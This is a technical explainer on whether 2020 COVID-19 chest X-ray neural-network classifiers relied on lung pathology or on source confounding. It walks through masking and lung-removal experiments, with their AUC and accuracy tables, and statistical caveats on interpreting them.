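# Evidence that COVID-19 chest X-ray classifiers did not rely on lung pathology

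## What were these classifiers, and why was their accuracy doubted?

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals were short of laboratory tests, and some tests took days to give a result. Chest X-rays were quick, cheap and available almost everywhere. From March 2020 onwards, research groups trained neural networks as classifiers, which labelled each X-ray "COVID-19" or "not COVID-19", and many of the groups reported accuracies above 90%. Other researchers soon suspected that the labels depended less on the lungs than on where an image had come from, and they devised several kinds of test to find out.

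### What COVID-19 looks like on a chest X-ray

An X-ray image records how much radiation passes through the body to a detector. Air stops very little of it, so the areas that show the lungs, called the lung fields, are dark in a healthy person. Bone, the heart and fluid stop more and look pale. In pneumonia, fluid and inflammatory material replace the air in part of a lung, which appears as a pale patch. *Descriptive analysis of a comparison between lung ultrasound and chest radiography* gives the standard definitions of two types of patch. A ground-glass opacity is a haze that blurs the edges of the blood vessels. A consolidation is dense enough to hide the walls of vessels and airways.

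*Frequency and Distribution of Chest Radiographic Findings in Patients Positive for COVID-19* (2020) describes 64 patients with COVID-19 in four hospitals, of whom 30 had consolidation and 21 had ground-glass opacities. The changes were often in the lower and outer parts of the lungs and on both sides, and were most severe 10 to 12 days after symptoms began. None of these findings is unique to COVID-19, whose signs overlap with those of other viral pneumonias, as *Role of Imaging in Diagnosis and Management of COVID-19* points out.

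Many infected people also have a normal X-ray. Of those 64 hospital patients, 20 had nothing abnormal on the first image. Timing explains some of these cases. *Diagnostic Value of Imaging Modalities for COVID-19* reports that X-rays often show nothing in the first two to four days. Of 350 patients in *Chest X-ray findings monitoring COVID-19 disease course and severity*, 130 had a normal first X-ray, and 48 of these developed abnormalities later. Mild illness probably explains more of the cases. For *Chest X-Ray Findings in 636 Ambulatory Patients with COVID-19*, Weinstock, Echenique and colleagues (2020) had 11 radiologists reread images from walk-in clinics around New York. The radiologists knew that every patient had tested positive, but they still called 371 of the 636 images (58.3%) normal. They also differed widely, with one calling 14% of their assigned images normal and another 86%.

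There is a limit to how accurately anyone can diagnose COVID-19 from a chest X-ray. The Cochrane review *Thoracic imaging tests for the diagnosis of COVID-19* (2022) pooled 17 studies of chest X-rays in people with suspected COVID-19. On average, the X-rays were read as positive for 73.1% of people who had the disease and negative for 73.3% of people who did not. In *Diagnostic performance of chest radiography in high COVID-19 prevalence setting*, an expert radiologist who did not know the laboratory results correctly classified 79.3% of 680 emergency patients.

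A network that is right 98% of the time needs some explanation, even though human performance is not a strict ceiling. The network might respond to patterns that radiologists overlook. The tasks also differ in difficulty, since telling very sick patients from healthy ones is easier than finding the infected among people who all have a cough.

### How a network is trained and scored

Nearly all the classifiers were convolutional neural networks. These networks process an X-ray as a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of one pixel. The first layer slides small filters across the grid and records how strongly each patch matches each filter. Later layers do the same with the output of the layer before them, combining simple patterns such as edges into textures and shapes. The last layer turns the result into a score between 0 and 1.

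The filters consist of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm compares the network's score for an image with the correct label, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many times over the whole training set. Because there were few COVID-19 images, most groups started with a network already trained on ImageNet, a database of more than 14 million ordinary pictures, and then trained it further on X-rays. Nothing in this procedure refers to lungs, so the network can learn to use any pattern of pixels that reduces the error.

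Researchers hold some images back from training to test how well the network does on new ones. In *Automatic Detection of Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19) Using X-ray Images*, Narin, Kaya and Pamuk (2020) had only 100 images, so they used cross-validation. They divided the images into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test set. This is an internal test, meaning the held-out images come from the same collections as the training images. An external test uses images from hospitals or collections absent from training. The generalization gap is the difference between the two results.

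A small example can define the usual measures. Suppose a network scores three infected patients 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and three uninfected patients 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the researchers count any score above 0.5 as positive.

- Sensitivity is the share of infected patients whom the network labels positive. Here it is 2 out of 3, or 67%.
- Specificity is the share of uninfected patients whom it labels negative, also 2 out of 3.
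- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random positive image gets a higher score than a random negative one. The six patients form nine such pairs, and the infected patient has the higher score in eight of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Accuracy is the share of all labels that are right, which is 4 out of 6 in the example. It depends heavily on the proportion of patients who are infected. Of the 680 emergency patients whom the expert radiologist classified, 547 had COVID-19, so calling all of them infected would have given an accuracy of 80.4%, slightly higher than the expert's. AUC does not depend on the proportion infected or on the choice of cut-off.

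### What researchers claimed in 2020

Narin and colleagues tested their networks on 50 X-rays of COVID-19 patients and 50 normal ones. The best network labelled 48 of the COVID-19 images and all 50 normal images correctly, for a sensitivity of 96%, a specificity of 100% and an accuracy of 98%. They said the study's main problem was its small number of images, but they expected the method to help doctors make decisions in clinical practice.

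The best-known classifier of the period was COVID-Net, an open-source network introduced in *COVID-Net* (Wang and Wong, 2020) and revised as more images became available. The first version had 68 COVID-19 images from 45 patients and an accuracy of 83.5% across four categories. A later version used 13,975 images from five public repositories, of which 358 showed COVID-19, and reached 93.3% accuracy across three categories, with a sensitivity of 91% for COVID-19. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, report 92% accuracy for a version in between, on a test set with only 31 COVID-19 images. Wang and Wong called their network "by no means a production-ready solution". They also checked which parts of the image it relied on and concluded that these were mainly in the lungs.

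*Evaluating Convolutional Neural Networks for COVID-19 classification in chest X-ray images* (2024) reports that Apostolopoulos and Mpesiana reached 96.78% accuracy with a network called MobileNet v2. In *Finding COVID-19 from Chest X-rays using Deep Learning on a Small Dataset*, Hall and Paul (2020) compared 102 COVID-19 cases with 102 cases of other pneumonia, which should be harder, and still obtained an AUC of 0.95.

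Within a year, members of that last group had come to doubt their own result. In *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021), Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, including Hall and Paul, wrote that the earlier dataset was of "questionable utility". They assembled better images, trained again and got an AUC of 0.997 on an internal test, which they found "suspiciously high" given how hard expert radiologists find the task. They also checked the tests behind 15 results from earlier papers. One test used the training images themselves, thirteen were internal, and only one used images from a source that was not in the training data.

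### Source confounding

An internal test is unreliable here because of how the groups built their datasets. Most took their COVID-19 images from a single public repository that Joseph Cohen and colleagues had started on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data. It held 144 frontal X-rays when Maguolo and Nanni wrote their paper. For images without COVID-19, the groups used other collections, many of them large hospital archives from before the pandemic, so an image's label corresponded to the collection it came from.

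A hypothetical team takes 100 X-rays of COVID-19 patients from collection A and 100 X-rays of other people from collection B. All of the A images, and none of the B images, have a small white letter in one corner. The team trains a network on 80 images from each collection and tests it on the remaining 20 of each. If the network responds only to the letter, it gives every A image a high score and every B image a low one, so its sensitivity, specificity and accuracy are all 100% and its AUC is 1. The team then tests it on 40 X-rays from a third hospital, half of them from infected patients and none with a letter. The network gives all 40 the same low score, so it misses every infected patient, and its accuracy falls to 50% and its AUC to 0.5.

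This is called source confounding. COVID-19 images and other images come from different collections, so a classifier can predict the label by recognising the collection. The letter is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the available data but has no reliable link to the disease. Neither more images from A and B nor cross-validation would expose the problem, because the letter would still predict the label perfectly. Joseph Janizek, who later examined several of these classifiers with Alex DeGrave and Su-In Lee at the University of Washington, calls the complete separation of positives and negatives by source "worst-case confounding". He told the university's Allen School of computer science that known techniques for weakening such associations fail when the association is perfect.

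In this example, a network trained on A and B might also respond to real pneumonia, or respond only to that, and its internal score would be the same. With source confounding, a high internal score doesn't show whether the network uses the lungs or ignores them. To find out, researchers had to change the images or the hospitals. Maguolo and Nanni blacked out the centre of each X-ray, and Ben Ahmed and colleagues found much lower performance on images from unseen sources.

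### Adults against children

One case of source confounding involved an obvious difference in patients' ages. Ben Ahmed and colleagues found that several groups took their normal or pneumonia images from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients were on average over 40. A toddler's chest differs in size and shape from an adult's, and convolutional networks can detect size. A network could therefore do very well on such a dataset by separating adults from small children.

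Narin and colleagues reported 98% accuracy using a dataset of this kind. Their 50 normal images came from a collection on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, which Maguolo and Nanni describe as paediatric. The first version of COVID-Net's dataset also used Kaggle pneumonia images, and a later group that built on the COVID-Net data added new images because the healthy ones had been of children. The published scores don't show how much of the accuracy came from age. Age is also a hard confounder to remove, because the size of the lungs and ribs is visible inside the lung fields and would remain visible if the letters in the corners were erased.

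### Other signs of source

Most of the other signs are less obvious than age, and some come from the ordinary routines of a hospital.

- Laterality markers are the letters or metal tokens that show which side of the body is left or right. Their shape and place vary from hospital to hospital.
- Other text and symbols, such as dates and arrows, often sit near the corners.
- The position of the body affects where the shoulders, arms and diaphragm fall in the frame. The Allen School's account lists it, along with text markers, among the features that the COVID-19 classifiers relied on.
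- Projection is the direction of the beam. For a standard X-ray the patient stands facing the detector and the beam passes from back to front. Patients too ill or too infectious to move get a front-to-back image from a portable machine at the bedside, and this was common practice for COVID-19. Projection can therefore go with the label even within a single hospital.
- Contrast differs with the machine and the software. Maguolo and Nanni noticed that images in CheXpert, a large public collection, had visibly stronger contrast than the others they used.
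- Cropping changes the proportions of an image and what remains at its edges. Many early COVID-19 images came out of PDF files of journal articles, where someone had already cut, shrunk or otherwise processed them in unknown ways.

A classifier can also use signs of treatment as a shortcut. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) trained networks to detect a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest drain. The AUC was 0.85 when the test patients with a collapsed lung had drains and 0.77 when they had none. A classifier that relies on the drain is of little use to doctors, because they need the diagnosis before they insert one.

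### The precedent from 2018

Source confounding was known in radiology before the pandemic. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The rate of pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data from the two. A network trained on both had an AUC of 0.931 on test images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana, the third system. Another network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Metal laterality markers were a strong clue, but most regions of an image were enough to identify the hospital without them. Zech and colleagues then built training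 sets with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, varying only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. With equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the internal AUC rose to 0.899 while the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. Most COVID-19 datasets of 2020 were even more imbalanced, with a COVID-19 rate of 100% in one collection and zero in the others.

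## Can a network classify the images with the centre blacked out?

Maguolo and Nanni, two researchers at the University of Padua, ran a masking test, which hides part of each image and measures how well a classifier still does. They covered the middle of every X-ray with a black square, so that the network could not look for pneumonia in the lungs, and trained it to name the collection that each image came from. If the border is enough for that, it is also enough to separate "COVID-19" from "not COVID-19" in any dataset with source confounding.

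### Four collections and a black square

Maguolo and Nanni used four X-ray collections. One was Cohen's COVID-19 repository, with 144 frontal images. The other three had no COVID-19 images: the NIH archive, with 108,948 X-rays of 32,717 patients; CheXpert, with 224,316 X-rays of 65,240 patients; and the Kaggle set of 5,863 X-rays of children. From these three, they kept only images labelled "pneumonia" or "no finding", except that they used every diagnosis in the CheXpert test images because there were so few.

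They resized each image so that its shorter side measured 360 pixels, then blacked out a central square with sides of 240, 270 or 300 pixels. On a square X-ray, the smallest mask leaves about 56% of the image visible, the 270-pixel mask about 44%, and the 300-pixel mask about 31%, a frame 30 pixels wide. More of an oblong X-ray stays visible because the mask is always square. If the longer side is 440 pixels, for example, the largest mask leaves about 43%.

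A square doesn't match the shape of the lungs, so some lung tissue can remain visible around it. Maguolo and Nanni judged that they had removed nearly all the information about the patient's health. Other groups have instead cut the lungs out along their outline, as in *Validating deep learning inference during chest X-ray classification for COVID-19 screening*.

The network was AlexNet, a convolutional neural network from 2012 that was fairly simple by 2020 standards. Maguolo and Nanni shrank the masked images to AlexNet's input size of 227 × 227 pixels and trained the network for 12 passes through the data. They used two images from the other training collections for every COVID-19 image, and added random flips, small shifts and small rotations to get more variety from the few COVID-19 images they had.

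The COVID-19 repository had no separate test set, so the researchers divided its images into 11 parts for cross-validation. A random division would have made the task too easy, because a network might classify a COVID-19 test image correctly from its resemblance to training images from the same hospital. So they kept all the images uploaded by one doctor in the same part, as far as the repository's incomplete records allowed.

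### Naming the collection

In the first task AlexNet had to choose among the four collections. Maguolo and Nanni then calculated an AUC for each pair of collections.

| Pair of collections | AUC, 300-pixel mask | AUC, 270-pixel mask |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 repository and NIH | 0.9212 | 0.9283 |
| COVID-19 repository and CheXpert | 0.9652 | 0.9871 |
| COVID-19 repository and Kaggle | 0.9898 | 0.9937 |
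| NIH and CheXpert | 0.9956 | 0.9995 |
| NIH and Kaggle | 0.9997 | 0.9998 |
| CheXpert and Kaggle | 0.9989 | 0.9997 |

The ideal AUC in this experiment is 0.5, which is what the network would score by guessing if the border held no sign of where an image came from. The higher the AUC is above 0.5, the more information the border contains about the image's source. For comparison, Maguolo and Nanni cite an AUC of 0.76 for an earlier network that distinguished pneumonia from healthy lungs on NIH images, with the lungs in full view. Recognising which collection an image came from was much easier than that, even with the lungs hidden.

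Traces of disease at the edge of the mask might have helped the network a little with the pairs that include the COVID-19 repository, since everyone in that repository was a confirmed or suspected case. They cannot explain the AUC of 0.9956 for NIH and CheXpert under the largest mask. Both are large American archives that contain healthy people as well as people with pneumonia, and neither has any COVID-19 patients. The results for pairs with the Kaggle set are less surprising, since the children's shoulders and arms remained visible.

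In a third run, Maguolo and Nanni tried to weaken two obvious clues, the contrast and the proportions of the image. They applied contrast-limited adaptive histogram equalisation, a standard way to even out contrast region by region, and cropped the top and bottom of each image until its height was between 90% and 100% of its width. The AUCs changed little. For CheXpert and Kaggle, for instance, the AUC was 0.9974. However, this run also used the smallest mask, and the extra visible area may have partly made up for the weakened clues, so the run doesn't show how much contrast and proportions had contributed.

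### Why so many COVID-19 images got the wrong label

AlexNet's labels look much less impressive than its AUCs. With the 300-pixel mask, it recognised only 88 of the 144 COVID-19 images (61%) and assigned 33 of the others to the NIH, 13 to CheXpert and 10 to Kaggle. (The row headings in the published table are out of order, but these counts come from the only row that adds up to 144.) With the 240-pixel mask, equalised contrast and cropping, it recognised 59 (41%). The extra processing therefore probably removed useful information, even though the AUCs barely changed.

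A network can miss 39% of the COVID-19 images and still have an AUC above 0.9, because the AUC depends on how images rank against each other, not on their labels. AlexNet gives each image four scores, one per collection, and the highest score decides the label. If a COVID-19 image scores 0.40 for the NIH and 0.35 for the COVID-19 repository, it gets the wrong label. But if a typical NIH image scores only 0.02 for the COVID-19 repository, the COVID-19 image still ranks far above it, which raises the AUC.

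The table of labels supports this explanation. AlexNet assigned only about 3% of the images from the other three collections to the COVID-19 repository. Calculated from the labels alone, the AUC for COVID-19 images against the rest would be the average of the sensitivity (61%) and the specificity (97%), or 0.79. The measured values were between 0.92 and 0.99, so most of the COVID-19 images that AlexNet mislabelled must still have scored higher for COVID-19 than most images from the other collections. Maguolo and Nanni also say the AUCs are high mainly because the network rarely assigned images from other collections to the COVID-19 one.

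### COVID-19 against the rest

The second task had only two labels, "COVID-19" and "not COVID-19", and was closer to what the published classifiers did. Maguolo and Nanni trained AlexNet on two of the three negative collections and ten of the eleven parts of the COVID-19 repository, then tested it on the third collection and the eleventh part. The lungs were still hidden. Recognising a familiar negative collection no longer helped, because the negative test images came from the collection left out of training.

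The AUC fell to 0.68 when the NIH collection was missing, 0.62 when CheXpert was missing, and 0.36 when Kaggle was missing. Maguolo and Nanni repeated the task with a looser division of the COVID-19 images, which kept each patient's images together but not each doctor's. The Kaggle figure rose to 0.42 and the other two stayed the same. Keeping each doctor's images together had made little difference, which suggests that AlexNet did not depend much on the habits of particular hospitals within the repository.

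An AUC of 0.36 means that the COVID-19 image got the higher score in only 36% of pairings with Kaggle images, whereas guessing would give 50%. To do that much worse than guessing, a network has to rely on a real pattern that leads it to the wrong class.

Maguolo and Nanni think the network learns to label anything that resembles the NIH or CheXpert images as negative and anything else as COVID-19. This would be the easiest rule to learn, because the NIH and CheXpert images each have a recognisable look, whereas the COVID-19 repository, to which doctors from all over the world contributed, has no consistent look. An X-ray of a small child without COVID-19 resembles neither NIH nor CheXpert images, so it might score 0.95. It would then rank above an X-ray of an adult with COVID-19, which looks a bit like an NIH image and might score 0.90.

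Two observations fit this account. AlexNet labelled nearly all the test images in this task as COVID-19, as it would if it treated everything unfamiliar as positive. Maguolo and Nanni also plotted the network's internal representation of the images with t-SNE, a method that arranges items on a flat map so that similar ones lie close together. The COVID-19 images lay nearer to each of the other collections than those collections lay to one another. I put more weight on the labels than on the map, because maps of this kind are easy to overinterpret. *Mask of truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2024) used t-SNE in a similar experiment on X-rays and photographs of the eye, and for the eye photographs the map did not match the classifier's performance.

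The scores of 0.62 and 0.68 are closer to 0.5 than the results of the first task, but they are weak evidence that leaving a collection out makes the test fair. The Kaggle result shows that the score depends heavily on how much the missing collection resembles the ones in training, and Maguolo and Nanni warn that the method may be hard to use for this reason. A classifier that calls nearly everyone infected would also be useless in a hospital, whatever its AUC.

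### From recognising the source to explaining published results

Later papers have sometimes confused the two tasks. Prajapati, Raj and colleagues (2021), in *Explanatory Analysis and Rectification of the Pitfalls in COVID-19 Datasets*, describe AlexNet as classifying COVID-19 and non-COVID-19 images with AUCs from 0.92 to 0.999 while the lungs were hidden. Those figures come from the first task, in which the network identified the collection each image came from, and the highest are for pairs of collections with no COVID-19 images. With the labels "COVID-19" and "not COVID-19" and a new negative collection, the AUCs ranged from 0.36 to 0.68. Prajapati and colleagues still correctly conclude that a network can learn to tell the datasets apart instead of detecting the disease.

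Maguolo and Nanni found that AlexNet could recognise the source of an X-ray from its border. Because most of the published datasets had source confounding, a network could have achieved very high accuracy on them without using the lungs. In their abstract, they go further and conclude that the networks "are learning patterns in the dataset" unrelated to COVID-19. The experiment makes this plausible but doesn't establish it for any particular classifier, because they did not test COVID-Net or the networks of Narin and colleagues on images with the lungs blacked out.

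Training a network on whole images and hiding parts only during testing is a more direct test of what that network uses. Sourget and colleagues did this with PadChest, a large Spanish collection of chest X-rays, for five conditions that included pneumonia but not COVID-19. For all five, the network did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. On the lungs-only images, its AUC for pneumonia was near or below chance.

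This is stronger evidence about the trained network, but the design has a weakness that Maguolo and Nanni's does not. A network trained on whole X-rays has never seen a large black shape, so some of the drop in performance may occur because the image is unfamiliar. Sourget and colleagues note that the edge of the mask may distort the features just inside the lungs. The scores also rose considerably when they kept a rectangle around the lungs, which includes the heart and other nearby tissue.

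Sourget and colleagues also checked an assumption behind every test of this kind, that the visible part of the image has little medical value. A radiology resident with five years' experience looked at masked images and identified only 2 of the 35 conditions present in the images without lungs. One was an enlarged heart, which the mask had left visible. Yet networks trained on images with a rectangle over the lungs reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple statistical model that used only the patient's age, sex and the projection of the X-ray reached 0.60, so the networks were using information in the border beyond these three facts.

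### The masked score as a baseline

Maguolo and Nanni proposed that anyone who reports a result on the Cohen repository should also report how well a network can detect the source of the same images with the lungs hidden. The masked score serves as a baseline for the test protocol, meaning how researchers choose the images and divide them between training and testing.

Suppose a team reports an AUC of 0.98 on whole images. If a network trained on the borders alone gets 0.95 on the same test, the 0.98 is very weak evidence that the first network can detect COVID-19. If the border network gets only 0.55, the team can at least rule out letters in the corners and other clues at the edges as the explanation for the 0.98.

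The difference between the two scores doesn't measure how much the lungs contributed. In the first case, the extra 0.03 might come from the disease, but it might also come from signs of the image's source that the black square hides along with the lungs. Maguolo and Nanni call their result a minimum because a network that sees the whole image has at least as many clues to its source. A high score on masked images can therefore discredit a test protocol, but the protocol may still be flawed if the score is low.

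Later work on larger collections suggests that the square hides a lot of the information that identifies an image's collection. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, sampled 100,000 images from each of four collections (NIH, CheXpert, PadChest and MIMIC-CXR, another American archive) and removed everything except the lungs, the heart and the large vessels beside them. The ResNet50 network still identified the right collection 98.96% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. AlexNet, the network Maguolo and Nanni used, scored slightly lower, averaging 95.5%, so their choice of network may be another reason to treat their figures as a minimum.

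Dack and Dai then tested which features of the images ResNet50 was using. When they cut the images into patches and shuffled them, which destroys the shape of the organs, the network's score fell only to 96.1%. When they shuffled every pixel, which also destroys the texture, it fell to 57.8%. Most of the information was therefore in fine texture, and some was in the overall distribution of light and dark, which shuffling does not change. A radiologist would not notice either one as a label, and a black square over the chest removes much of both.

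*Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* tested four networks on a later version of the COVID-Net dataset with everything outside the lungs blacked out. They performed as well on an internal test as they had before the masking. One of them, a ResNet50, found 87% of the COVID-19 images in that test but only 64% in a separate Spanish collection. The researchers concluded that an image's source was still recognisable from differences in contrast and noise inside the lung fields, even without letters or arrows.

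## Does accuracy survive when the lungs are cut out along their outline?

A black square placed over the lungs can leave some lung tissue visible, and it also covers the heart and spine. In *Validating deep learning inference during chest X-ray classification for COVID-19 screening*, Sadre, Sundaram and colleagues (2021) used a neural network to trace the lungs in every image so that they could remove the lungs and little else. They then trained classifiers on what remained. The best one was right 93.3% of the time on whole X-rays and 92.7% on X-rays without lungs.

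### One dataset in five versions

Sadre and colleagues used version 5 of COVIDx, the dataset behind COVID-Net. It had 13,958 training images and 1,579 test images, labeled as normal, pneumonia other than COVID-19, or COVID-19. Only 517 of the training images and 100 of the test images showed COVID-19. The COVID-19 images came from different collections than the others, so diagnosis was confounded with image source.

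Tracing an organ in an image is called segmentation. To segment the lungs, the researchers trained a U-Net, a convolutional network that labels each pixel instead of the whole image, on 2,400 X-rays with known lung outlines. In tests on two other sets of images, it found 96.8% of the lung pixels in 100 NIH images and 91.9% in 206 from Cohen's repository.

With these outlines, they made four altered copies of COVIDx:

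- "Lungs isolated" keeps only what is inside the outline.
- "Lungs removed" keeps only what is outside the outline.
- "Lungs framed" keeps only what is inside rectangular boxes drawn around the lungs.
- "Lungs boxed out" keeps only what is outside those boxes.

Following Wang and Wong, they also cropped the top 8% of each image to get rid of text printed there. Two of their five networks were later versions of COVID-Net, called CXR3-A and CXR4-A. The others were AlexNet, VGG-11 and ResNet-50, three general-purpose networks already trained on ImageNet. They trained each network afresh on each version of the dataset and tested it on the same version, with these accuracies:

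| Network | Whole image | Lungs isolated | Lungs removed | Lungs framed | Lungs boxed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-Net CXR3-A | 0.910 | 0.890 | 0.903 | 0.917 | 0.847 |
| COVID-Net CXR4-A | 0.913 | 0.903 | 0.913 | 0.897 | 0.863 |
| AlexNet | 0.917 | 0.887 | 0.873 | 0.910 | 0.817 |
| VGG-11 | 0.930 | 0.920 | 0.910 | 0.917 | 0.893 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.933 | 0.917 | 0.927 | 0.920 | 0.897 |

Removing the lungs along their outline cost between 0 and 4.4 percentage points, and boxing them out cost between 3.6 and 10. Each accuracy equals the average of the network's sensitivities for the three classes, as it would if the test had 100 images of each class. Guessing would therefore score one third, and the lowest figure in the table is 0.817. (If all 1,579 test images had counted equally, a network could have scored 56% by calling every image normal.)

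The small differences in the table mean very little. ResNet-50 found 92 of the 100 COVID-19 images when given whole X-rays. The standard error of that sensitivity is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 100), or 2.7 points, so the 95% margin is about 5 points either way. The margin for accuracy on 300 images is about 3 points. ResNet-50 labelled 280 of 300 images correctly with the lungs and 278 without them, so the test gives no good reason to think that removing the lungs made it less accurate.

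The same caution applies to Sadre and colleagues' suggestion that much of the useful information may lie outside the lungs. They point out that both versions of COVID-Net did better with the lungs removed than with the lungs isolated. But the difference was four images in 300 for CXR3-A and three for CXR4-A, and AlexNet and VGG-11 did slightly better with the lungs isolated.

### Why the box matters

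Cutting the lungs out of an X-ray along their outline leaves a hole that keeps their shape. The hole shows how large the lungs are, how high the diaphragm sits and where the heart begins. A network could use that shape to tell a child from an adult, or a deep breath from a shallow one.

The hole also depends on how accurately the U-Net outlined the lungs. It missed about 8% of the lung pixels in Cohen's images and about 3% in the NIH images. Most of the COVID-19 images in such datasets come from Cohen's repository, while COVIDx takes images of other patients from the RSNA set, which consists of NIH images. A classifier might therefore recognise COVID-19 images by their less accurately cut holes.

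An experiment on photographs of the eye shows that networks can tell classes apart by the size of the area a mask leaves visible. Sourget and colleagues trained networks to detect glaucoma from images that showed only the optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. When they slightly enlarged the visible area in the test images of one class but not the other, the AUC rose to 1.0, which means the networks separated the classes perfectly.

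Sadre and colleagues added the boxes to remove these traces of the lungs' borders and shape. A box hides the fine detail of the lungs' outline and any diseased tissue just beyond that outline, but its height, width and position still give some information about the size of the lungs.

Boxing out the lungs lowered accuracy. The five networks labelled 300 test images each, 1,500 in total, and made 119 errors on whole images and 205 with the lungs boxed out. The published sensitivities and predictive values are detailed enough to work out which errors increased.

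| Type of error, all five networks | Whole image | Lungs boxed out |
|---|---|---|
| Confused normal with other pneumonia (of 1,000) | 54 | 112 |
| Missed COVID-19 (of 500) | 48 | 55 |
| Wrongly labelled COVID-19 (of 1,000) | 17 | 38 |

In two thirds of the extra errors, the networks mixed up normal lungs and other kinds of pneumonia. *Biases associated with database structure for COVID-19 detection in X-ray images* (Arias-Garzón, Tabares-Soto and colleagues, 2023) describes COVIDx as a mixture of four COVID-19 collections and the RSNA set, which provides the control images. Most of the normal and pneumonia images therefore share a source, so a network has to rely on features of the patient to tell them apart. The COVID-19 images mostly came from other sources, and the networks still detected 89% of them with the lungs hidden. Source confounding would produce this pattern, although the comparison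 rests on small numbers and the false alarms also doubled. Applying the same protocol to data in which all the classes share a source would be a cleaner test.

### Information that is available and information that is used

Sadre and colleagues trained a new network for every version of the dataset. The ResNet-50 that scored 0.927 without lungs was trained on images with the lungs removed. Its score shows that the area outside the lungs contains enough information to separate the classes, but not that the ResNet-50 trained on whole images used that information.

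Two networks trained on whole X-rays from a dataset with source confounding could both be right 93% of the time, even if one responded only to white patches in the lungs and the other only to a letter in the corner. If a third network trained on images without lungs also reached 93%, that result wouldn't show which of the first two relied on the lungs, because it doesn't depend on how either of them works.

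To find out what a trained network uses, researchers have to keep its weights fixed and change the test images. Removing the lungs should lower the AUC to about 0.5 if the network responds only to the lungs, but leave it unchanged if the network responds only to the letter.

Retraining a network on images with the lungs cut out can discredit a dataset. Testing an already trained network on those images can discredit that particular classifier, although the unfamiliar blank areas may also lower its score.

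### COVID-19 classifiers trained on whole images

Haynes, Johnston and Elyan (2024), in *Generalisation challenges in deep learning models for medical imagery*, trained six COVID-19 classifiers on whole X-rays, then tested the same networks on images with a black box over the lungs. The training data came from a public dataset with 184 COVID-19 images from Cohen's repository and 5,000 other images from CheXpert. As a control, they made a second set of test images with the black box in a random place, to measure the effect of losing any part of the picture.

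Two of the networks, DarkCovidNet and Deep-COVID, were published COVID-19 classifiers. DarkCovidNet's original paper had more than 2,000 citations. Three others were copies of DenseNet-121, a widely used convolutional network, that differed in their earlier training. The last was a simple network with four convolutional layers. Each AUC is an average of three training runs.

| Network | Whole image | Random box | Box over lungs |
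|---|---|---|---|
| DarkCovidNet | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.842 |
| Deep-COVID | 0.989 | 0.982 | 0.910 |
| DenseNet-121, earlier training on ImageNet | 0.946 | 0.917 | 0.877 |
| DenseNet-121, earlier training on NIH X-rays | 0.629 | 0.597 | 0.453 |
| DenseNet-121, earlier training on NIH and COVID-19 X-rays | 0.881 | 0.864 | 0.614 |
| Four-layer network | 0.840 | 0.781 | 0.761 |

Four of the six networks still had an AUC above 0.75 with the lungs covered. These networks were trained on whole X-rays, with the lungs visible, so they must have learned to use something outside the lungs as well. This is direct evidence about trained COVID-19 classifiers, which neither Maguolo and Nanni nor Sadre and colleagues could provide.

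Haynes and colleagues conclude that the DenseNet-121 with ImageNet training relied "almost exclusively" on features outside the lungs, because covering the lungs lowered its AUC by only 0.04 compared with the random box. But the size of the fall doesn't measure how much the lungs contributed. For example, a network might give an image 3 points for a letter in the corner and up to 2 points for white patches in the lungs. If only the COVID-19 images have the letter, they score between 3 and 5, and the others score between 0 and 2. With the lungs covered, the COVID-19 images all score 3 and the others all score 0. The AUC is 1 both times, even though the lungs had supplied up to two fifths of a score. A high AUC under the box therefore proves that a network uses something outside the lungs, but not whether it also uses the lungs.

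DarkCovidNet probably used both areas. Its AUC fell by 0.158 when the box covered the lungs and barely changed when the box was elsewhere. Signs of an image's source can also lie inside the lung fields, so this drop doesn't show that the model had detected pneumonia. In this dataset, the CheXpert images were at most 500 pixels on a side, while the COVID-19 images ranged from 500 to 3,500. Resizing them for the network may leave differences in sharpness across the whole image.

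Earlier training on chest X-rays seems to have changed what the networks relied on. Covering the lungs lowered the AUC of the DenseNet-121 previously trained on both NIH and COVID-19 X-rays from 0.864 to 0.614, the largest drop in the test. Another research group had already trained this network on more than 3,000 COVID-19 images from a private clinical collection, so either the extra COVID-19 data or chest X-ray training in general could explain the difference. The network previously trained only on NIH X-rays can't show which explanation is right, because its AUC on whole images was only 0.629, too low to fall much further.

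### A comparison on other chest conditions

Sourget and colleagues combined both designs in an experiment on PadChest. It covered an enlarged heart, pneumonia, a partly collapsed lung, air around the lung and fluid around the lung, so its figures don't apply to COVID-19. They took 93,203 images, made the same five versions as Sadre and colleagues, trained a DenseNet-121 on each version, and tested every network on every version.

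When networks were trained and tested with the same kind of masking, the AUC for fluid around the lungs was between 0.85 and 0.93, even when a box covered the lungs. The images therefore contained useful information outside the lungs, and the better scores of the whole-image networks with the lungs hidden show that they used some of it.

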